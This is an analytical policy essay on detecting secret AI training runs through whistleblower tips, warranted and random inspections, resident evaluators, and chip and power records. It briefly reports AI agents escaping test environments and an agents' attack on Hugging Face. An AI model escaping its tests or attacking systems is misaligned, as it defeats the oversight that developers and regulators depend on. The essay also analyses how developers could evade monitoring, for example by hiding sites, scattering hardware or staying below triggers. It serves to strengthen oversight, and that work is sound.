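That is little compared with the $10 billion that the developer in the earlier example gained from concealment, so the police are probably the stronger threat.

The AI Office can enter premises only within the EU. If a developer trains its models in Texas, inspectors in Dublin could enter its European office but couldn't inspect its chips. The purpose of their visit would also have to be to check the product, not the model. If they came across evidence about the model, the amended Act seems to let the office use it, since the Act requires only that such information be used for its purposes. But they probably couldn't arrange a visit to look for that evidence.

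The Act also exempts most research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, a secret training run is outside the Act until the developer releases the model or loses control of it.

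So far the Commission has only asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Brussels had learned of some of these incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A request for documents can't uncover what the company doesn't know. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January.

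### Warrants in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In September 1975 an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked to inspect Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed that OSHA needed a warrant.

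This administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal one. Police must show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, while a safety inspector can instead show that she chose the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria. She can also get the warrant without telling the company, so her visit can still be a surprise.

Random inspections of AI data centres would fit this rule well. If Congress required developers to register their clusters and authorised inspections, an inspectorate could pick sites from the register at random and show a judge how it picked them. It should do this before the first visit, because waiting until an owner refuses entry could leave time to hide violations. OSHA returned to Barlow's with a court order almost four months after the owner's refusal, while in the earlier example two days were enough to remove nearly all the undeclared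 chips.

The inspectorate would never pick an undeclared site by drawing from the register. It would need specific evidence, such as a credible report from an employee, to enter one. If Congress made concealment a crime, the police could use the same evidence to seek a criminal warrant.

Courts let inspectors enter a few kinds of business without a warrant, reasoning that people who join a closely regulated industry expect less privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a yard that dismantled cars, the Supreme Court set conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also tell owners what to expect and limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

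AI developers would probably not count as a closely regulated industry today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated and said it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. A detailed licensing law might eventually make AI a fifth, but an inspectorate that skipped warrants on that basis would risk a court ruling against its inspections. It would also gain little, since it can get warrants in secret.

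*Patel* held that a business must normally have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before officials can punish it for refusing. Officers who suspect tampering may guard the records in the meantime. Guarding a hotel's guest book is simple, but a data centre's staff can delete logs remotely, so a warrant should let inspectors copy the logs at once.

Federal rules require nuclear reactor operators to give government inspectors immediate access, equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Congress could attach similar conditions to a licence for large training runs.

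These rules would also apply to treaty inspectors. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States requires consent or a warrant before inspectors can enter a private site. An AI treaty that promised access within 24 hours would therefore need a judge who could rule on a warrant within that time.

### Checking exported chips abroad

American officials have no right to enter a data centre in another country. BIS, the US export control agency, carries out end-use checks. An officer visits a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to confirm that the goods are going, or have gone, where the buyer said. An export licence can require the buyer to accept a visit, but the host government can still block it. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the checks and sends its own officials along, so it knows about each visit in advance and could warn a company that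 wanted to hide diverted chips.

Under a policy BIS set in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the more restrictive Entity List. China allowed some overdue checks soon after the policy was set, so the threat seems to have had an effect. But a company that needs to show an inspector 1,000 chips could borrow them from another site in far less than 60 days.

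BIS also has very few inspectors. Grunewald reported in June 2025 that a single export control officer was responsible for inspections and investigations across Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes the main suspected smuggling routes through Singapore and Malaysia. The agency's budget was $191 million. Suppose that officer could visit 100 of 1,000 relevant sites a year. Each site would have a 10% chance of a visit, so even if every visit to a violator exposed the violation, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the gain to deter it. A second officer would double the chance of a visit and halve the required penalty.

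### Annual audits and resident evaluators

Outsiders mostly scrutinize frontier developers in the United States by appointment or at the developer's invitation. Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual audits. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that such oversight is voluntary and that the companies still largely control what outsiders see.

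A scheduled audit works reasonably well for checking how a company has behaved over a long period, such as whether it ran the safety tests it promised. Inventing a year of test results at short notice would be difficult, and many employees would notice. But a developer can fit a three-month training run between annual audits, just as it can between fixed quarterly visits, and the longer gap gives it more time to tidy its records.

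Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could help because evaluators used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release, but the agents' attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which an outsider can't learn by questioning its model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

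Anthropic has made the most progress in giving outside evaluators access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's findings but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

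Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is also a business partner of Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluations. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have such commercial ties.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment than Altman's.

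According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly fair because METR is at Anthropic by agreement, while bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't choose its regulator or send the examiners home.

A resident evaluator has some advantages over an inspector who comes for a day. She can notice a large job on the internal schedule, hear about it over lunch and ask to see the records before anyone has a reason to delete them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. But staff can keep a secret project off the systems she uses, and she can't demand entry to a warehouse the company says it doesn't own. An inspector with a warrant for the warehouse could find any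 chips hidden there, even without knowing anything else about the company.

A resident evaluator would also need permission to report what she learned about compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly for commercial reasons. A government enforcing a limit on training would need this information, so the evaluator's contract would have to let her report it to the government in confidence.

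The draft of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Lori Trahan published on 19 November would make resident evaluation mandatory for developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in three years. They would have to admit on-site assessors and give them access to internal models and staff (Kasanmascheff). Developers would choose their assessors at first, and the Commerce Department would assign them once enough licensed assessors were available. Government assignment would remove assessors' incentive to please the company that hired them. The assessors would judge how well developers controlled catastrophic risks, which is a different task from searching for undeclared chips.

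### What surprise visits have achieved in other industries

The best evidence that inspections change behaviour comes from workplace safety. For years California's safety agency inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in high-hazard industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or companies' survival.

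The same researchers later found a similar effect in federal inspections, which reduced serious injuries by about 9% over the following five years. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces with a statistical model instead of its existing method. An AI inspectorate should be careful about using such a model, because a developer that worked out how it chose sites could make its own site look safe. The inspectorate could use a model for some visits and choose the rest at random.

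These studies compare inspections with no inspections, so they can't separate the effect of surprise from that of the visit itself. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers and colleagues, 2017) tested surprise directly by randomly assigning 12 Danish hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors checked 113 indicators of quality and safety, and found breaches 0.6 percentage points less often in the unannounced visits, a difference well within the range of chance.

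This null result seriously challenges the idea that surprise always reveals more. One possible explanation is that hospitals can't fix many of their weaknesses even when they know the inspection date. The hospitals had also volunteered for the trial, so even the unannounced group knew inspectors might come. Neither explanation suggests that surprise would be useless against a developer that could delete a log in minutes.

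In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), Barnett, Olenski and Jena found that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff take more care while inspectors are present and then relax.

Drug factories are a closer comparison, because some manufacturers deliberately falsify their records. The US Food and Drug Administration usually visits American factories unannounced but has often given foreign ones weeks of notice. From 2014 to 2015 it tried short-notice and unannounced visits in India. According to Katherine Eban's book *Bottle of Lies* (2019), the share of inspections that led to the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. This wasn't a randomised trial, so part of the rise may have come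 from inspecting different factories or from inspectors being more suspicious.

If surprise raised the detection probability for AI violations by the same proportion, a 20% chance would become 32%, and the fine needed to deter a $10 billion violation would fall from $50 billion to about $31 billion. This extrapolation is optimistic, and the evidence behind it is weak. The Californian results are much more reliable, but most workplace injuries come from neglect, and an employer can reduce them by repairing machines it had no reason to hide. A developer concealing a training run may respond to inspections by hiding it better. Inspectors in all of these studies also knew which building to visit, so the results don't show how often they would find an undeclared data centre.

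## How tips and inspections work together, and where both fail

Tips and inspections make up for each other's main weaknesses. Inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know exists, however strong their legal powers, but an employee, a supplier or a foreign intelligence service may be able to tell them where it is. A verifier can't fairly fine a company on someone's word alone, but inspectors can check whether the tip is right.

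A whistleblower's reward may also depend on an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest discouraging false allegations by paying only for those the verifier can confirm independently. The simplest way to confirm a report of hidden chips is to inspect the site.

### From a tip to evidence

Suppose that a verifier oversees 1,000 known sites and that 2% of them, or 20, contain a hidden violation. Over a year, a credible tip arises at 30% of the violating sites and at 1% of the compliant ones, where the informant is mistaken or lying. The verifier then receives tips about 6 violating sites and about 10 compliant ones. The probability that a site with a tip really contains a violation is

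(0.02 × 0.30) ÷ (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 38%.

A visit to a site named in a tip is 19 times as likely to reach a violator as a visit to a randomly chosen site, so it is well worth making. But a verifier that imposed penalties based on tips alone would punish more innocent companies than guilty ones.

Suppose that inspectors recognise 90% of the violations at sites they visit and wrongly report violations at 1% of compliant sites. If they report a violation after a tip, the probability that it is real rises to 98%. After a random visit, that probability would be only 65%, because few randomly chosen sites contain a violation. If the inspectors find nothing after a tip, the probability of a violation falls to 6%, which is still three times the rate among randomly chosen sites and a good reason to return. These figures assume that informants and inspectors make unrelated mistakes. If an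 unlabelled but lawful server room misled both, the inspectors' report would add much less evidence to the tip.

Tips also help the verifier catch more violators with the same number of visits. With 116 random visits a year, it would catch about 10% of violators. If it used 16 of those visits to follow up tips and made the other 100 at random, it would catch about 33%. The penalty needed to deter the developer that gains $10 billion from concealment would then fall from about $96 billion to about $30 billion.

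The verifier still needs random visits because nobody reports 14 of the 20 violating sites. Hearing nothing about a site is only weak evidence that it complies, lowering the probability of a violation from 2% to 1.4%.

When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would normally have the verifier start by asking the company to explain. After a tip about hidden chips, that would warn the company, so a different order makes more sense:

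1. Check whether the company has already declared the chips.
2. Compare the tip with records the company doesn't control, such as customs data.
3. Visit the site without mentioning the tip.
4. Ask the company to explain what the inspectors found.
5. If doubts remain, investigate the company more closely.

For the last step, Baker and colleagues suggest temporarily sampling more of the company's staff, chips and computing jobs. This burdens the company, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order. They also take an idea from arms control research: a permanent commission of experts from both sides could help settle misunderstandings between states.

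### Protecting the informant

An inspection can expose the person whose tip prompted it. If inspectors arrive two days after an engineer asked her manager an awkward question, and go straight to a hall that only 20 people may enter, the company will have a short list of suspects.

Random visits make it harder for a company to tell that a whistleblower has reported it. If the verifier makes 20 random visits and 2 tip-led visits in a year, the chance that a given visit followed a tip is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. An innocent company would therefore have little reason to suspect its staff.

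A guilty company can draw a stronger conclusion because it knows there was something to report. Suppose that the verifier oversees 100 sites, so that each has a 20% chance of a random visit. If there is also a 30% chance that someone reports a violating site, and the verifier follows up every tip, the chance that a visit to that site followed a tip is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%.

Making 60 random visits instead of 20 would lower this to 42%. Frequent visits are expensive, but they protect informants as well as catch violators. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so a visit from its inspectors is seldom unusual.

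Inspectors also have to behave the same way on every visit. They could always search several rooms and, after a tip, include the suspect hall among them. The verifier could keep the reason for the visit from its own inspectors so that they can't reveal it, but inspectors who don't know what they are looking for may miss it.

Waiting a few weeks before inspecting would make the link to the informant less obvious, but a three-month training run might finish in the meantime. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had also complained to their managers before going elsewhere. Disguising the reason for an inspection is of little use to such people, who need legal protection more.

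The regular private meetings that Baker and colleagues propose protect the informant earlier, when she first speaks to the verifier. They could also help employees discover violations. The company would load its declarations onto a computer, and each employee would read those about her own work. Representatives of both sides would supervise without seeing the screen. The verifier would take only a hash of the declarations, to confirm that they matched the ones it had received. An engineer who knew that her project used 5,000 chips could see that the company had declared 500, even if she had never suspected a violation.

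A company might try to keep the best-informed people away from these meetings. The verifier could compare the attendee list with scientific publications and social media, and check whether those present know what their supposed jobs require. Anyone who attended under a false role would also be a witness to the deception.

### Malicious tips

Paying only for confirmed reports discourages people from lying for money, but it doesn't deter a competitor who wants inspectors to disrupt a rival's work or a former employee who wants revenge.

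If malicious tips raised the share of compliant sites named in a tip from 1% to 5%, the verifier in the first example would receive about 55 tips a year instead of 16, and only 11% of them would be right. Visiting all 55 sites would use nearly half of the 116 available visits and expose no more violators than visiting the original 16.

A quick check of outside records could remove many of the false tips. Suppose that power and delivery records are consistent with 80% of true tips and 20% of false ones. About 15 tips would remain, and 33% of them would be true. The verifier would also have set aside one true tip in five, so it should give the sites named in the tips it set aside a higher chance of a random visit.

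Random visits also protect innocent companies. If inspectors visited only after tips, every visit would look like an accusation, and a competitor could damage a company's reputation just by prompting a visit. When most visits are random, investors and journalists can't infer much from a visit.

### Who decides on a visit

In a domestic system, the inspectorate can choose the site and ask a judge for a warrant. An international agreement can either let governments approve each visit or let the monitoring system trigger some automatically.

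Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in monitoring data trigger visits automatically, so that no government would have to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. That is a considerable advantage, given that no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Political approval has advantages too. A government may refuse to join an agreement if a software fault could send foreign inspectors into a data centre its armed forces use. Officials can consider things a formula would miss, such as a military crisis in which the host might mistake inspectors for spies. A violator that knows the trigger's threshold can also stay just below it, whereas a council can act on a suspicious pattern that nobody anticipated.

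But requiring political approval for an inspection can endanger informants. Council members will want to see the evidence before they vote, and the accused state or its allies may sit on the council. One version of MIRI's draft treaty has a council of only the United States and China, so the accused state would always have a seat on it. Automatic inspections don't require showing the council the evidence.

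Automatic triggers are therefore easier to justify for visits than for penalties. A visit based on a 38% probability is reasonable because it does limited harm if the suspicion is wrong, but a penalty needs far better evidence and some political judgement. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, to prevent abuse of verification tools that can also enforce rules.

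However, a rule that every plausible tip triggers a visit would work poorly, because anyone can send a tip and a convincing liar could choose where inspectors go. The verifier's professional staff could instead judge each tip and send inspectors when independent records support it. The council could keep the power to stop a visit by a large majority vote, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

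At the most important sites, the parties could station inspectors permanently. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If inspectors were always present at a data centre, no government would have to accuse another to get an inspection, and staff couldn't infer from the inspectors' presence that someone had talked. This works only at sites the verifier already knows about.

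### Where the two tools fail together

At a known site, a violator has to escape both tools. If tips have a 30% chance of exposing the violation and random visits have a 20% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of detection is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

At an undeclared site there are no random visits, so inspectors need a tip before they can do anything. If there is a 30% chance of a tip and a 50% chance that inspectors get in before the evidence is gone, the chance of detection is

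0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

Deterring a $10 billion violation would take a penalty of about $23 billion at the known site and $67 billion at the undeclared one. A developer would therefore prefer the undeclared site if it cost about the same to run.

People on a small, loyal team are less likely to send a tip, and without a tip, inspectors are less likely to visit an undeclared site. A higher reward may not help if team members believe in the project or fear their government.

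A complicit government can defeat both tools by threatening informants and refusing entry to inspectors. The verifier would then depend heavily on other countries' intelligence services. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They expect that smaller states could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to know if the other was cheating. This arrangement would fail if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations.

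Spreading hardware over many sites hinders inspections more than tips. A team that can search one large data centre in a day might need weeks to visit 50 small ones, and after the first visit, the operator would expect the rest. Tips could still be useful because, as Baker and colleagues argue, running a very scattered network would probably take many accomplices. But someone who maintains one small cluster may not know it is part of anything larger.

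A violation can also finish before inspectors arrive. Suppose an insider notices a training run after four weeks and takes two weeks to decide to report it, and the verifier takes another two weeks to check her tip. Inspectors arrive after eight weeks, in time to stop a three-month run but two weeks too late for a six-week one. This problem is likely to grow because developers need less compute over time to reach a given capability.

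No penalty can deter a violator that expects to gain more than it could lose, so detecting one helps only if others can stop its project in time.

### When AI systems do the research

Automation could reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this, nearly all of them self-reported and many of them released while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

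- Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.
- Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.
- By August, AI agents were working about six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, and 19 times as many in research teams (Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*).

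Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic's share prospectus doesn't define a code contribution and discloses that outsiders haven't verified several of the company's operating metrics.

Some outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). People remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant. However, METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but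 argues that publishing the details could help others develop AI faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

Anthropic's workforce grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, Infobae reports. But most employees would know nothing about a secret project, so the number of people such a project needs matters more than total headcount.

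In the earlier example, 200 people knew about a violation and each had a 1% chance of reporting it. If higher productivity let a company reduce that team in proportion, the chance of at least one report would fall as follows:

| Productivity | People who know | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 200 | 87% |
| 2 times | 100 | 63% |
| 12 times | 17 | 16% |
| 100 times | 2 | 2% |

Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported an average productivity gain of twelve times to METR in informal polls and interviews. That figure is probably too high for this purpose, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and a project also needs work that AI can't yet do. The measured doubling in the speed of progress is a more cautious guide, although it doesn't translate directly into team size either. The last row matches a scenario in which companies of 100 people do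 the work of 10,000. Anthropic considers this possible, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

The people who remain may also notice less. By Anthropic's own count, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who approves that much AI-written code can't examine all of it closely, so could help with a prohibited project without realising it.

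Companies may also employ fewer junior staff. Financial Express reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, though technical hiring still grew overall. Most of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample were mid-level staff or executives, so losing junior employees might not reduce tips much. But senior staff usually have more shares to lose, which may deter them from reporting.

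The main counter-argument is that AI research still needs buildings and hardware. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and legal staff among the people who could reveal an undeclared data centre. Lists of contributors to AI models run to hundreds of names but probably leave out most of these people. Someone also has to order the violation, even if AI systems do all the engineering.

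These workers are less likely to realise that something is wrong, since an electrician may not know whether a building is on the verifier's register. If 100 of them each had a 0.2% chance of reporting the site, adding them to the 17 researchers in the table would raise the chance of at least one report from 16% to 31%. They would help much less in exposing undeclared use of a declared data centre, where everything they see looks normal. At declared sites, the verifier will therefore need to rely less on tips and more on inspections and monitoring equipment as automation advances.

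AI systems might also become informants. Baker and colleagues raise the idea of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the planned violation. Such a system would need a way to reach the verifier that its developer couldn't block, and a reliable way to tell a violation from ordinary secrecy.

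The verifier could use AI too. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors that examine confidential records and then have their memory wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. Checking a developer's records is harder than this test because the developer may have written them to deceive the auditor. After the attack on Hugging Face, companies may also hesitate to let an outside AI agent into their systems.

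### What other evidence can cover

Wasil and colleagues compare a good verification system to Swiss cheese, in which each slice has holes but the other slices cover them. Satellite images, power data and chip records can cover some of the holes in tips and inspections:

| Problem | Evidence that could help | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports an undeclared site | Satellite images, power use, customs data | Small or well-hidden sites |
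| A small team misuses declared chips | Power measurements, network taps | Small jobs |
| A government blocks access | Intelligence, satellites, foreign suppliers' records | What the chips computed |
| Hardware is scattered | Chip records from the factory onwards | Chips sold before tracking began |
| The violation ends before the visit | Hashes and power logs the verifier already holds | Copies of the finished model |

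Chip records are particularly useful because they don't depend on the size of the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting chip factories, where the floor area and the number of chipmaking machines limit how many chips a factory could have produced. A verifier could then compare production with declared stocks. Chips already in circulation are harder to account for, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to work out afterward who owns many of them and where they are.

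Banks may notice purchases that nobody inside a company reports. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's suspicious activity report that uncovered an international bribery scheme and led authorities to seize more than $100 million. A similar report about a shell company buying AI servers could give inspectors an address. It would also help protect an informant from suspicion, because the company couldn't assume that an employee had talked.

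Krawec proposes a public database of news, patents, company announcements and hardware shipments, modelled on the one IAEA analysts use. Independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. Krawec considers confidential inventories of data-centre hardware much less feasible for now, because they would need a central authority with the power to demand them. Inspectors could also visit new data centres during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms before anyone installs chips.

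None of this evidence fully replaces an insider who knows what the chips are doing. The hardest case to detect is a short training run on scattered, untracked chips, carried out by a few people and many AI agents with a government's support. The verifier might discover it only through intelligence gathering or the finished model's effects, such as a sudden scientific or military advance. Baker and colleagues warn that these effects may not be apparent until the model has caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage, especially if the developer uses it only internally.
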